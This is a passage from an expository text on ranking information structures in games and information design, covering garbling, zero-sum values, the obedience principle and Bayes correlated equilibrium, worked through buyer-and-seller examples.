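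Most of Blackwell's reasoning carries over to common-interest games. The strategies that give the highest joint payoff are always an equilibrium, because any deviation that helped one player would raise the joint payoff further. So we only need to compare the highest joint payoff the players can attain with each set of messages. Players who hold the old messages can imitate the new ones by garbling their own messages and following a shared coin. They can do at least as well without the coin, because their payoff is an average over its possible results. At least one result gives them the average or better, and they can agree beforehand to act as if it had come up.

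The proof of the converse follows the single-person proof, except that the decision problem becomes a game in which each player names a message. The single-person proof requires a convex set from which to separate π′, so the condition allows a shared coin. Mixing two coordinated garblings gives another coordinated garbling, but the same need not hold for individual garblings.

The comparison covers only the best equilibrium. If buying the good requires both partners' consent, both refusing is an equilibrium however much they know, because neither can change the outcome alone. Lehrer and his coauthors also considered several forms of correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator helps the players coordinate, and the kind of garbling that gives the exact condition depends on the solution concept.

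Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, apply the theorem to a human and an AI assistant who share the same payoffs but observe different things. The assistant can take an action, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. By the theorem, a coordinated garbling of their observations never raises the best joint payoff, but more information can change how often the assistant waits. In one example, the assistant knows which of two types of code it has, and the human sees some or all of her operating system's version number. If she sees only the first digit, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask before running the code. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should run one type without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also show that better information for the human can lower the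 joint payoff if she ignores what the assistant's decision to wait reveals.

### When one player's gain is the other's loss

In a *zero-sum game*, what one player wins the other loses. Such a game may have several equilibria, but they all give Player 1 the same expected payoff. This payoff is the game's *value*, the most she can guarantee herself whatever her opponent does. We therefore don't have to choose which equilibria to compare.

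It also explains why more information does not hurt a player when interests are strictly opposed. She can ignore what she learns and still guarantee her old value, even if her opponent knows she has the information. But the competing firms' interests are not strictly opposed. The leader expands output because the follower would harm herself as well as him by refusing to reduce hers.

Marcin Pęski characterised the ranking exactly in 2008. Player 1's value is at least as high under π as under π′ in every zero-sum game if and only if one can garble Player 1's messages in π, and Player 2's messages in π′, so as to arrive at the same information structure. Half of the proof is a single line. Write V for Player 1's value:

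V(π) ≥ V(π with Player 1's messages garbled) = V(π′ with Player 2's messages garbled) ≥ V(π′).

Garbling Player 1's messages can only lower her value, and garbling Player 2's can only raise it.

It follows that if both players become better informed, neither is sure to gain in every game. Player 1 is sure to be no worse off only if her own information stays the same or improves while her opponent's stays the same or gets worse. Information here includes what the players' messages reveal about each other. Pęski proved the theorem for finitely many messages. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021), in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, extend it to countably many, and Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend it to a broad class of continuous messages.

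Gensbittel and colleagues also prove that new information matters in zero-sum games only if it would be valuable to at least one player on its own. For example, neither of the inspector's two coded words is informative by itself, so giving one to each opponent leaves the value of every zero-sum game unchanged. The same words can be very useful to two partners with a common interest. If the partners earn 1 for giving matching answers when the good is High and different answers when it is Low, they can always earn 1 by each repeating the word she heard. Without the words, their expected payoff is at most 1/2.

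More information can also keep making a difference indefinitely when two people play against each other, whereas for one person who keeps receiving reports, each further report eventually matters little. Gensbittel and colleagues construct a sequence of information structures in which each step gives both opponents one more signal. Between any two structures in the sequence, the value of some zero-sum game differs by at least a fixed amount. Two structures far along the sequence give each player the same beliefs about the state, the same beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on for many levels before they differ.

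### When interests are mixed

Most mechanisms fall between these two cases. A buyer and a seller, for example, both want a sale but disagree about the price. Ranking information structures by their equilibrium payoffs in every possible game is nearly useless. Gensbittel and colleagues measure the distance between two structures by the largest gap between their sets of equilibrium payoffs, over all two-player games with payoffs between −1 and 1. For a large class of structures, this distance is either 0, when the two are equivalent, or 2, the largest possible.

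Suppose two players receive independent reports that are each right with probability 0.75. In some game, raising that probability to 0.76 moves one player's equilibrium payoff from almost the top of the range to almost the bottom. In the game that shows this, Player 1 does best to report her beliefs honestly, and Player 2 is rewarded for working out from that report which information structure they are in. Player 1's payoff then depends almost entirely on Player 2's verdict. Player 1 would like to lie but cannot gain by it, because the small part of her payoff that she controls rewards honesty.

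Gossner (1997), in *Comparison of information structures*, compares sets of equilibria instead of payoffs. He considers games in which everyone knows the payoffs, so messages serve only to coordinate behaviour. One structure is *richer* than another if, in every game, it can produce every equilibrium outcome the other can. He proves that this holds exactly when the players can *faithfully reproduce* the other structure's messages from their own.

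An example with two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge shows why the reproduction has to be faithful. If both go, they crash and get 0. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both wait, they get 6 each. A mediator picks one of three plans with equal probability: both wait, only the northbound driver goes, or only the southbound driver goes. The mediator then privately tells each driver only her own part. A driver who hears "wait" thinks the other is equally likely to wait or go, so waiting gives her 4 on average and going gives her 3.5. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other will wait, so going gives her 7 instead of 6. Following the mediator's instructions is therefore an equilibrium, and each driver gets 5 on average.

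If a public die that shows which plan applies replaces the whispers, each driver can still work out what the mediator would have whispered to her. But when the die shows "both wait", each knows that the other will wait and prefers to go, so the equilibrium fails. The drivers know more with the die, because the whispers are an individual garbling of it, but the die is not richer in Gossner's sense. That would require each player to learn no more about the others' garbled messages from her original message than from her own garbled one.

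Gossner's order ranks sets of outcomes and leaves open whether anyone is better off. A richer structure can make everyone at least as well off as before, in the sense that every old outcome is still available, but it may also bring new and worse equilibria. (Bergemann and Morris's order, individual sufficiency, deals with outcomes in games where payoffs are uncertain.)

*Positive Value of Information in Games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2002) studies when information cannot hurt anyone. The condition is that one of the payoff combinations the players could reach together is best for every player at once. That combination is then an equilibrium payoff, and every player likes it at least as much as any equilibrium payoff under a coarser information structure. The theorem compares the best equilibrium with more information to all the equilibria with less. The condition holds for a person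 deciding alone, so Blackwell's comparison is a special case. It also holds for players with a common interest.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell a card game in which both players do worse when both see a hidden card than when neither does. One player guesses aloud whether the card is red or black, and then the other guesses. If the guesses match, each gets $2. If they differ, the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to contradict the first, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2. The first player can no longer count on the second to contradict a correct guess, since that would leave the second with nothing. No outcome is best for both players, because each would most like to be the only one who is right.

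Bassan and colleagues (2003) also prove a converse. For any range of feasible payoffs (a convex polyhedron) in which no single point is best for everyone, they construct a game with that range and two information structures, one coarser than the other, such that some player prefers an equilibrium under the coarser structure to every equilibrium under the finer one. The feasible payoffs alone therefore cannot rule out harm from more information when interests conflict, though the result does not imply that more information is harmful in every such game.

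Even without direct conflict, better information for everyone can leave some people worse off. Sato and Shimizu (2025), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, study people who decide one after another, each with a private signal and a view of what earlier people did. They call one information structure more socially valuable than another if it gives every person a higher expected payoff whatever their preferences, and they prove that this is strictly more demanding than the Blackwell order. Because nobody's actions directly affect anyone else's payoff here, a person who loses despite a better signal of her own must be learning less from the choices of those before her.

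Lagziel and colleagues rank public sources by a still stricter condition on equilibria. Each source, or *oracle*, can distinguish some states but not others, and may publish any message based on what it can distinguish, while the players' private information stays fixed. One oracle *dominates* another if, for each of the other's disclosure policies, it has a policy that leads to exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes. A larger set is not enough, because it might include outcomes that everyone dislikes, and an oracle cannot choose which equilibrium the players settle on.

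Lagziel and colleagues describe two rock bands that must each choose to play today or tomorrow, knowing that a storm will hit on one of the two days. If both know which day, both play on the clear one, split the crowd and earn $1 million each. If only one band knows, it plays on the clear day and expects $1.8 million, while the other picks a day at random and expects $450,000. The uninformed band does worse, but the bands' combined expected earnings rise from $2 million to $2.25 million because they sometimes avoid competing for the same crowd. An oracle can inform only one band even with a public message, because the bands start with different private information and read the same announcement differently. It can therefore make outcomes possible that full disclosure rules out.

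If messages are deterministic, one oracle dominates another exactly when it can reproduce the beliefs that the other's messages would give all the players at once, given what they already know. It therefore need not distinguish two states that the players can tell apart themselves. If messages may be random, and the players' private information does not divide the states into groups that are common knowledge among them, an oracle dominates another only if it can distinguish every pair of states that the other can. This is because a random message may be more likely in one state than in another, and an oracle that cannot distinguish the two states cannot send such a message, even to players who can tell them apart.

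Matching every equilibrium in every game is a demanding requirement. A designer who already has one equilibrium that works only needs to know whether it still holds after the disclosure policy changes. An individual garbling is enough to preserve it under conditions that do not depend on whether the players' interests agree.

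## When an equilibrium survives less disclosure

Suppose that the participants' strategies σ form an equilibrium under a disclosure policy π. The designer would like to tell them less, perhaps because detailed reports are expensive or give away trade secrets, and is considering a coarser policy π′. The same behaviour is still an equilibrium under π′, and leads to the same outcome in each state, if two conditions hold:

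1. *Individual garbling*: each participant's new message comes from her own old message by a random rule that uses nothing else.
2. *Constant behaviour*: each participant behaves identically after any two old messages that can lead to the same new message.

A participant who receives m′_i does not know which old message she would have received. She can keep the same behaviour only because it is constant across all the old messages that are possible given m′_i. We write σ′_i(m′_i) for this common behaviour.

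The argument for this result is close to the one for a person deciding alone. If everybody else behaves as before, the only change for one participant is that a garbled copy has replaced her own message. She can treat the others' actions as part of the uncertain state, so her earlier behaviour remains her best choice if she can still carry it out.

### The proof

Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, writes the equilibrium condition separately for each message and doesn't divide by the message's probability, which makes the conditions easy to add up. For participant i, message m_i and alternative action b_i, let

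D_i(m_i, b_i) = Σ_ω Σ_{m_−i} p(ω) π(m_i, m_−i|ω) [u_i(σ(m), ω) − u_i(b_i, σ_−i(m_−i), ω)].

The subscript −i stands for everyone except i. The bracketed term is what i loses by switching to b_i when the state is ω and the others have received m_−i. So D_i is the average loss from switching after m_i, multiplied by the probability of receiving m_i. The strategies σ are an equilibrium exactly when every D_i(m_i, b_i) is at least zero.

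Let D′_i(m′_i, b_i) be the same quantity under π′ and σ′. To calculate it, replace π′ by its definition as an individual garbling,

π′(m′|ω) = Σ_m γ_1(m′_1|m_1) × … × γ_n(m′_n|m_n) π(m|ω).

Whenever m can lead to m′, constant behaviour means that everyone acts after m′ as they did after m, so the bracket has the same value as before. In particular, it does not depend on which new messages the others received. We can therefore sum over those messages, and for each j other than i the probabilities γ_j add up to 1. Only i's own garbling rule remains:

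D′_i(m′_i, b_i) = Σ_{m_i} γ_i(m′_i|m_i) D_i(m_i, b_i).

Each term on the right is a probability times a nonnegative number, so the sum is nonnegative and nobody gains by deviating.

The outcome stays the same, for a similar reason. Whichever new messages follow m, the participants do what they did after m, so each combination of actions is just as likely in each state as before.

The buyer example provides a check on the formula. At a price of 1, a buyer who reads the report of an inspector who is right three times in four expects to gain 5.5 from buying after "good" and 2.5 after "poor". Each report comes half the time, so the two values of D for the alternative of refusing are 2.75 and 1.25. A clerk then copies the report and writes the opposite word one time in three. For a copy that reads "good", the formula gives 2/3 × 2.75 + 1/3 × 1.25 = 2.25. Direct calculation gives the same value,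 since the probability of High after such a copy is 7/12, the good is worth 5.5, the gain is 4.5, and half of that is 2.25.

The proof also covers several cases that the statement does not mention:

- Staying out of the mechanism is one of the alternatives b_i, so the participation constraint survives along with the other constraints.
- If participants have private types, the proof works for each type separately, provided that behaviour is constant for every type.
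- The clerks may share a coin. The proof needs each participant's new message to depend on the others' old messages only through her own old message, and this is true of any coordinated garbling.

It also shows that incentives do not get weaker. If we divide by the probability of m′_i, the loss from deviating after m′_i is an average of the losses after the old messages that could have led to it. The smallest loss can therefore rise but not fall. Under full disclosure at a price of 1, the buyer loses at least 1 by refusing, whichever message she gets, so she also loses at least 1 under every coarser policy.

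### Why the result does not run the other way

Suppose the price is 4 and the buyer always buys. She loses 2 on a Low good and gains 4 on a High one. With no information about quality, she is willing to always buy as long as her average gain is at least zero, and it is 1. That average can be positive even though she loses on a Low good. If she knows the quality, her gain must be at least zero for each quality separately, and this fails for a Low good.

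Yamashita (2018), in *Optimal Public Information Disclosure by Mechanism Designer*, describes the same asymmetry for mechanisms in general. Under full disclosure, the incentive and participation constraints must hold for each realisation of the designer's information, while under no disclosure they need to hold only on average. Bergemann and Morris likewise treat more information as adding incentive constraints.

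Three prices show the possibilities.

| Price | Gain from buying a Low good | Gain from buying a High good | Average gain | Buyer who knows the quality | Buyer who knows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 | Always buys | Always buys |
| 4 | −2 | 4 | 1 | Buys only High | Always buys |
| 6 | −4 | 2 | −1 | Buys only High | Never buys |

At a price of 1, both gains are positive, so always buying survives any change of policy in either direction.

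At a price of 4, always buying is an equilibrium without disclosure but not under full disclosure. The good is worth 4 when the probability of High is 1/3, so the buyer keeps buying as long as no message lowers the probability below that. Reports from an inspector who is right at most two times in three never lower it that far, so the seller could hire such an inspector and still sell every good. By the theorem, always buying then remains an equilibrium if a clerk garbles the reports or the seller stops publishing them.

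At a price of 6, a buyer who knows the quality buys only High goods. She cannot do this once the seller withholds that information, because her choice depends on it.

### When behaviour depends on the lost message

At a price of 6, the theorem therefore fails without the assumption of constant behaviour. Silence is an individual garbling of full disclosure, but it merges a message after which the buyer bought with one after which she refused. Whether she now buys or refuses, the outcome changes in one of the states. Always buying would lose her 1 on average, so she never buys, and the seller, who used to sell every High good, sells nothing.

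The condition applies to everybody, including people whose own information does not change. Adding a repairer to the example shows why. A High good and a repaired Low good are each worth 8 to the buyer. The repairer earns 3 by repairing a Low good and loses 5 by repairing a High one. He sees the inspector's report, which is always right, and the buyer sees nothing. At a price of 6 she always buys, because the repairer will fix any Low good and she gains 2 either way. If the report is withheld from the repairer, repairing every good would lose him 1 on average, so he repairs nothing. The good is then worth 5 to the buyer on average, and she refuses it because she can no longer rely on the repairer, even though her own information is the same as before.

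Losing a message can also matter when the message carries no information about the state. Suppose two friends who want to meet go to one café if the day's published lottery number is odd and to another if it is even. If the newspaper stops printing the number and each friend tosses a coin instead, each visits the two cafés as often as before, but they meet only half the time. They could agree to always use one café, which would be an equilibrium, but with a different outcome.

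A private coin can replace a lost message if nobody else's behaviour depends on that message. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (2024) proves a similar result for games with many moves. Under its condition, a player can discard part of her information and randomise instead, and every equilibrium has a counterpart with the same payoffs in which she does so. A weaker condition guarantees only that some equilibrium uses the compressed information. In the paper's example, Bob acts the same way in every such equilibrium whatever Alice has done, so another equilibrium of the original game is lost.

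### When one participant receives another's message

In an example of individual garbling, two buyers are each offered a good from the same batch at a price of 4, so the goods are either both High or both Low. The seller tells only the first buyer the quality. The first buyer buys only High goods, and the second always buys. The seller then changes the policy and sends the second buyer a copy of the first buyer's message.

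This is an unrestricted joint garbling, and constant behaviour holds because the first buyer's message is unchanged and the second buyer had only one old message, a blank, so her behaviour cannot have varied. But the equilibrium fails because she now refuses Low goods. The proof does not apply here because the garbling rule for the second buyer's message depends on the first buyer's message. The rule therefore no longer multiplies each old inequality as a whole, and instead selects the part of the sum in which the good is Low, which is negative.

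Checking that each participant's own message has become less accurate is not enough to show that an equilibrium survives. In the four-state guessing game of Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, both players still name the state they see when separate readings replace the shared one, but the outcome changes. Altering each player's message separately could not have turned the shared reading into the separate ones, because the players' errors in the shared reading always coincide.

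Information can also pass between participants without the designer's help. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) studies mechanisms in which some participants may see others' moves before making their own, as can happen in online auctions and on blockchains. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. If there are two bidders whose values for the item are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, each bids half her value in equilibrium. Someone who values the item at 80 bids 40, and someone who values it at 50 bids 25 and loses. But if the second bidder sees the bid of 40 before making her own, she can bid 41 and win, although she values the item less. The designer has sent her no message, but seeing the bid has the same effect as being told the first bidder's value, since a bid of 40 reveals a value of 80.

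### When the rules use the message

The theorem compares two disclosure policies under the same mechanism. The mechanism's rules may depend on participants' actions and on the state. For example, a bill sent after delivery can be higher for a High good, and the buyer's payoff u_i(a, ω) includes this bill. But if the rules depend on the message, changing the disclosure policy changes the rules too.

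Suppose the seller prices the good according to the report of the inspector who is right three times in four, charging 6 after "good" and 3 after "poor". The good's expected value to the buyer is then 6.5 or 3.5, so the buyer gains 0.5 on average either way and always buys. Behaviour is constant, and disclosing nothing is an individual garbling of the report, but it isn't clear what price to charge without the report.

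If the seller keeps charging 6 or 3 as the inspector advises, the buyer can infer the report from the price, so the seller has withheld nothing. If the seller always charges 6, the buyer refuses, because the good is worth 5 to her. At 3 she buys, but the seller's average revenue drops from 4.5 to 3. At 4.5 she buys and both sides do as well on average as before, but the outcome in each state changes. A Low good, for example, used to cost 3.75 on average and now costs 4.5.

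If buyers differ, a single price may earn less than prices that vary with quality. Suppose half of all buyers are collectors, who value a Low good at 2 and a High one at 8, and the other half would pay 2 for either. A seller who publishes the quality and then sets the price charges 2 for a Low good, which everyone buys, and 8 for a High one, which only collectors buy, earning 3 per visitor on average. A seller who publishes nothing can charge 5 and sell only to collectors, for an average of 2.5, or charge 2 and sell to everyone, for 2. Yamashita calls this benefit of disclosure the "flexibility effect", because the more the designer reveals, the more closely the rules can depend on the facts. But revealing more also adds constraints that the designer must satisfy, which works against this benefit.

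### When uncertainty itself matters

Like Blackwell's theorem, the result needs participants who maximise expected utility, and people who dislike being unsure may not. At a price of 1, let the buyer suffer an additional loss of 20μ(1−μ) if she buys, where μ is the probability she gives to High. The loss is zero when she is certain and largest, at 5, when she thinks both qualities equally likely. Her gain from buying is

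1 + 6μ − 20μ(1−μ).

Her gain from buying is 1 if she knows that the good is Low, 7 if she knows that it is High, and −1 if μ, the probability she assigns to High, is 1/2. She therefore buys under full disclosure, whatever the quality, and refuses under no disclosure. The equilibrium fails even though no disclosure is an individual garbling of full disclosure, her behaviour under full disclosure doesn't vary with quality, and the price is fixed. It does survive a small amount of garbling. She refuses only when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.62, so she would still always buy if her information came from an inspector who is right 95% of the time.

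The beliefs at which she buys therefore fall into two ranges with a gap between them. An expected-utility maximiser cannot have such a gap, because if she takes an action at each of several beliefs, she also takes it at any average of them. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) uses this property to distinguish the two kinds of receiver. Someone with other attitudes to risk may take an action after every message but refuse it at the prior. The buyer is an example, since she always buys if the seller reveals everything but refuses at the prior.

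Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano (2025), in *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design*, give a condition for one receiver. Merging all messages that lead to the same action never changes the receiver's action, whatever the prior, if and only if the set of beliefs that favour each action is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. (If the receiver has private types, the condition applies to each *action plan*, which lists what every type does.) Convexity is sufficient because the belief after a merged message is an average of the beliefs after the original messages. It is necessary because, if two beliefs favour an action but some average of them does not, a policy can split a prior equal to that average into the two beliefs. The receiver then takes the action after both messages but not after the merged one. The buyer with the fear of uncertainty is an example,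 with beliefs 0 and 1 and prior 1/2.

Payoffs that are linear in beliefs always meet this condition, but other payoffs can too. If the buyer's loss were 10μ(1−μ), her gain from buying would never fall below 0.6, so she would buy at every belief and merging messages would not change her choice. In an example from Murra-Anton and colleagues, one action's payoff is linear in the probability p of a state and the other's is 1/4 − p(1−p). The two payoffs cross only once, so each action is best on a single range of beliefs.

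Biased belief updating raises a related problem because, as *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) notes, it typically breaks linearity. Murra-Anton and colleagues find that merging remains safe if the bias turns any mixture of two accurate beliefs into some mixture of the two distorted ones. With only two states, any bias meets this condition if a person's belief rises with the accurate one. For instance, a buyer who overreacts to every report still buys above some accurate probability of High and refuses below it.

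Convexity is no longer enough when people care about what they might have been told as well as what they were told. Murra-Anton and colleagues illustrate this with a chief executive who benefits personally from a project that may be bad for shareholders. Her reputation suffers if she invests when no possible report could have justified it. To put numbers on a version of their example, let the private benefit be 0.5 and the loss of reputation 0.6, and suppose her payoff also includes shareholders' expected gain or loss. A report is "bad" half the time (an expected value of −1 to shareholders), "doubtful" a quarter of the time (−0.4) and "fair" a quarter of the time (0.1). Because a fair report was possible, investing doesn't harm her reputation. She invests after "doubtful", gaining 0.1, and after "fair", gaining 0.6. If these two reports are merged, the combined report has an expected value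 of −0.15. No possible report now justifies investing, so her reputation would suffer if she invested. Her payoff from investing would be 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.6 = −0.25, so she doesn't invest.

Zeng (2026), in *Persuasion of interacting receivers*, extends the analysis to several people who may care about each other's beliefs. In one example, two people choose between a generous act and a selfish one, without knowing whether others will see what they do. The second person returns a kindness if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the first person is generous and at least an 80% chance that nobody is watching. She is also generous if both probabilities are at or below those levels. One message gives her probabilities of 100% for the first person's generosity and 80% for privacy, and another gives her 50% for each. She is generous after both. If the sender merges them into the single message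 "be generous", the probabilities become about 54% and 52%, neither condition holds, and she turns selfish.

The other example in Zeng is stranger, because merging one person's messages changes another person's behaviour. The first person acts if she gives a certain state a probability of at least 60%. Two of her messages lead her to act, one by raising that probability to 80% and the other by raising it to 60%. The second person acts only if she thinks it likely enough that the first has reached 80% in the wrong state. If the sender merges the first person's two messages, her probability becomes about 65%, so she still acts. But she can no longer reach 80%, so the second person stops acting, even though her own messages haven't changed.

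Zeng shows that a sender can often avoid such failures by disclosing somewhat more than the action. In the first example, it is enough to tell the second person which of the two reasons applies, and the fearful buyer only needs to be told to buy and which quality she is buying. In general, this approach works when people's beliefs can be divided up by a series of yes-or-no questions, each about whether some expected value is above a threshold. The questions can be about the state, other people's actions, and the answers to earlier questions about other people's beliefs. The action alone is always enough for participants who maximise expected utility and do not care about beliefs as such.

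### Everything between the original policy and the bare recommendation

If strategies are pure, a new message meets the constant-behaviour condition exactly when it still reveals the action the participant would have taken under the old one. The least informative such policy tells each participant only that action. The equilibrium also survives any policy in which each participant's new message is a garbling of her own old one and still reveals the action.

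Suppose an inspector awards the grades A, B, C and D equally often, and the probability of High is 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The good is then worth 7.4, 6.2, 3.8 or 2.6, and at a price of 6 the buyer buys after A or B. The seller can merge A with B, or C with D, or both. Doing both reduces the report to pass or fail. A passing good is worth 6.8, so the buyer gains 0.8 on half of all goods, and her average gain is 0.4, the same as with four grades. The seller could also relabel a random half of the B goods as A. The seller cannot merge B with C, because the merged grade is worth 5 and the buyer would refuse the B goods she used to buy.

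With several participants, the designer can choose a different level of detail for each. One can receive the full grade and another only the word "buy".

When buyers have private types, the designer can merge fewer messages, because the report has to preserve what every type does. Suppose some buyers can do their own repairs and value every good 2.5 more than the others do. At a price of 6 they also buy after C, when the good is worth 6.3 to them, but not after D, when it is worth 5.1. The shortest report that preserves everyone's behaviour now needs one message for A and B, one for C and one for D, so a pass-or-fail report is too coarse wherever the seller sets the cutoff.

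If a participant randomises, the message can name the probabilities she should use, as in Zeng, and the same reasoning applies. The designer can also randomise for her and send only the result. She is willing to follow it because she randomises only between actions that are equally good for her, so the recommended action was a best choice after every old message that could have led to it.

### Equilibria that survive every policy

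In an *ex post equilibrium*, each participant's strategy is a best reply whatever the state and the others' private information turn out to be, provided that the others follow their own strategies. With types t = (t_1, …, t_n), and strategies that do not depend on the designer's messages, the condition is

u_i(σ_i(t_i), σ_−i(t_−i), ω, t) ≥ u_i(b_i, σ_−i(t_−i), ω, t) for every i, b_i, ω and t.

Häfner and colleagues trace ex post equilibrium to Hurwicz in 1972 and to Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin in 1979. It is less demanding than requiring a strategy to be best whatever the others do. For example, two friends who always meet at the same café, and don't mind which one it is, are in an ex post equilibrium, but either would want to go elsewhere if the other did.

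An ex post equilibrium survives every disclosure policy. Whatever a participant learns, her expected loss from deviating is an average of her losses in the individual cases, and none of these is negative. This holds even when the new policy is not a garbling of the old one, for example because it adds information or passes one participant's information to another. Always buying is an ex post equilibrium at a price of 1 but not at a price of 4.

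The converse also holds for behaviour that does not depend on the designer's messages. If such behaviour survives every policy, it survives the one that tells everybody the state and everybody's type, and under that policy the equilibrium condition is the inequality above for every state and every combination of types. But a designer may be unable to reveal participants' types. If the designer can disclose only the state, the inequality has to hold in each state on average over the others' types, which is easier to satisfy. A designer choosing between two particular policies does not need this much robustness either. Always buying remains an equilibrium when the seller charges 4 and hires an inspector who is right 60% of the time, although it is not an ex post equilibrium.

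An ex post equilibrium remains an equilibrium whatever players learn about the state and each other's private information. Häfner and colleagues prove that pure-strategy ex post equilibria also survive players seeing each other's moves, but mixed ones may not. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, there is no unknown state or private information, so choosing at random is trivially an ex post equilibrium, but a player who sees her opponent's move before choosing will stop choosing at random.

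### What the designer can gain from silence

When an equilibrium survives less disclosure, everyone's expected payoff stays the same, including the designer's. For example, a seller who charges 1 earns 1 per good whether or not buyers know the quality. Apart from saving the cost of the reports or keeping a secret, a designer can gain from withholding information only if the participants move to an equilibrium that did not exist with fuller disclosure.

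At a price of 4, silence raises the seller's average revenue from 2 to 4 because always buying becomes an equilibrium. At a price of 6, it lowers revenue from 3 to 0. The old behaviour, buying only High goods, does not survive at either price.

Because payoffs do not change, an equilibrium can also survive less disclosure when the designer cannot commit to a policy. Such a designer sees the state and then sends the most profitable message, so the designer's incentives matter as well as the receiver's. Murra-Anton and colleagues prove for one receiver that, if the beliefs favouring each action plan form a convex set, any such equilibrium has a counterpart in which the designer only recommends actions. The receiver reacts to unexpected messages as in the original equilibrium, so deviating earns the designer no more than before, and the designer's payoff from not deviating is unchanged. The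 result covers perfect Bayesian and sequential equilibrium, two standard refinements for games in which people move in turn. It need not extend to stricter refinements that limit what the receiver may believe after an unexpected message.

When the old equilibrium survives, a new one may exist beside it, and the theorem doesn't determine which one people will play. If the two farmers who might share their harvests both read a perfect forecast before signing, it is an equilibrium for both to refuse whatever the forecast says. Each farmer behaves the same way after either forecast, so by the theorem refusing is still an equilibrium when the forecaster stays silent. Neither farmer can put the agreement into effect alone, so neither loses by refusing if the other refuses. Silence also makes sharing an equilibrium, but the farmers benefit from the missing forecast only if they both sign.

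## Recommendations, reachable outcomes and unwanted equilibria

A seller who replaces four grades with pass or fail is in effect telling the buyer what to do. Any designer can do the same. Suppose the participants' strategies form an equilibrium under some disclosure policy. The designer can instead tell each participant only which action she would have taken under that policy. By the summing proof, following these recommendations is an equilibrium and leads to the same outcome in each state.

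Economists call this the *recommendation principle* or *obedience principle*. Anyone who wants to know which outcomes some disclosure policy could bring about only has to look at policies whose messages are actions. Let d(a|ω) be the probability that such a policy recommends the list of actions a = (a_1, …, a_n) in state ω. The policy satisfies *obedience* if, for every participant i, every recommended action a_i and every alternative b_i,

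Σ_ω Σ_{a_−i} p(ω) d(a_i, a_−i|ω) [u_i(a_i, a_−i, ω) − u_i(b_i, a_−i, ω)] ≥ 0.

A participant learns something from her recommendation about the state and about what others are doing. The inequality means that, given this information, she does not gain by doing b_i instead. Bergemann and Morris introduced the term *Bayes correlated equilibrium* for a joint distribution of actions and states that satisfies all these inequalities. If participants start with private information t = (t_1, …, t_n), the recommendations may also depend on t, and the inequality must hold for every t_i.

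The concept extends correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974 for games without an unknown state. Correlated equilibrium applies, for example, when a mediator whispers "go" or "wait" to two drivers at a narrow bridge. In Bergemann and Morris's survey, the extension's practical appeal is that d enters every inequality linearly, so a computer can find a designer's best outcome by linear programming without searching through disclosure policies.

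### The buyer at a price of 6

At a price of 6, the buyer gains 2 on a High good and loses 4 on a Low one. Let h be the probability that she buys if the good is High, and l the probability that she buys if it is Low. She follows a recommendation to buy if

1/2 × h × 2 − 1/2 × l × 4 ≥ 0, that is, h ≥ 2l.

She follows a recommendation to refuse if she would not gain by buying instead, which requires h ≥ 2l − 1. This condition holds whenever h ≥ 2l, so the reachable pairs are exactly those in which she is at least twice as likely to buy a High good as a Low one.

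These pairs, written with h first, form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1/2). If the seller discloses nothing, the buyer never buys, which gives (0, 0). Full disclosure gives (1, 0). To reach (1, 1/2), the seller recommends buying every High good and a random half of the Low ones. A recommended good is then High with probability 2/3 and has an expected value of exactly 6, so the buyer is just willing to pay. No policy can sell more Low goods while selling every High one.

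An outsider who can't influence the buyer and doesn't know what she has heard can also use the triangle. If sales records showed that buyers took 60% of High goods and 40% of Low ones, no information the buyers might have had could explain it, and the outsider would have to reconsider the assumed payoffs or prior. Bergemann and Morris call this the metaphorical use of information design, because the designer is only a device for working out which outcomes are possible.

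With several participants, the correlation between their recommendations also matters. Suppose two neighbours are each offered a good from the same batch at a price of 6, and each gains an extra 0.4 if both buy, because they can share spare parts. The seller wants to sell every High good to both. Let l be the probability that each neighbour is told to buy when the goods are Low, and r the probability that both are. Obedience requires 2.4 + 0.4r ≥ 4l. If the neighbours always receive the same recommendation, r equals l, and l can be as high as 2/3. If their recommendations coincide as seldom as possible, l cannot exceed 0.625. If instead each loses 0.4 when both buy, because spare parts are scarce, the best policy never recommends a Low good to both. This allows an l of 0.4, while identical recommendations allow only about 0.36. In this kind of example, Bergemann and Morris find that public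 messages work better when one person's action makes the other's more attractive, and private messages work better when it makes the other's less attractive, even for a designer who only counts sales.

### When the buyer has her own inspector

So far the buyer has known nothing except what the seller told her. Suppose she has her own inspector, who is right with probability q, and the seller's messages come on top of the inspector's word. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, solve the same problem for a regulator who wants to keep a depositor from running on a bank. In terms of the buyer, their formula for the reachable pairs becomes

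l ≤ h/2 − max{0, 3q/2 − 1}.

| Accuracy of the buyer's own inspector | Largest chance of selling a Low good if every High good sells | Smallest possible chance of selling a High good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2/3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

When q is 0.8, the 0.30 combines the Low goods the buyer takes after each of the inspector's two reports. The inspector calls one Low good in five "good", and the buyer takes all of these unless somebody warns her. After "poor", the probability of High is only 0.2, so the seller can recommend at most one in eight of the Low goods called "poor", along with all the High ones. The buyer therefore takes at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.3 of the Low goods.

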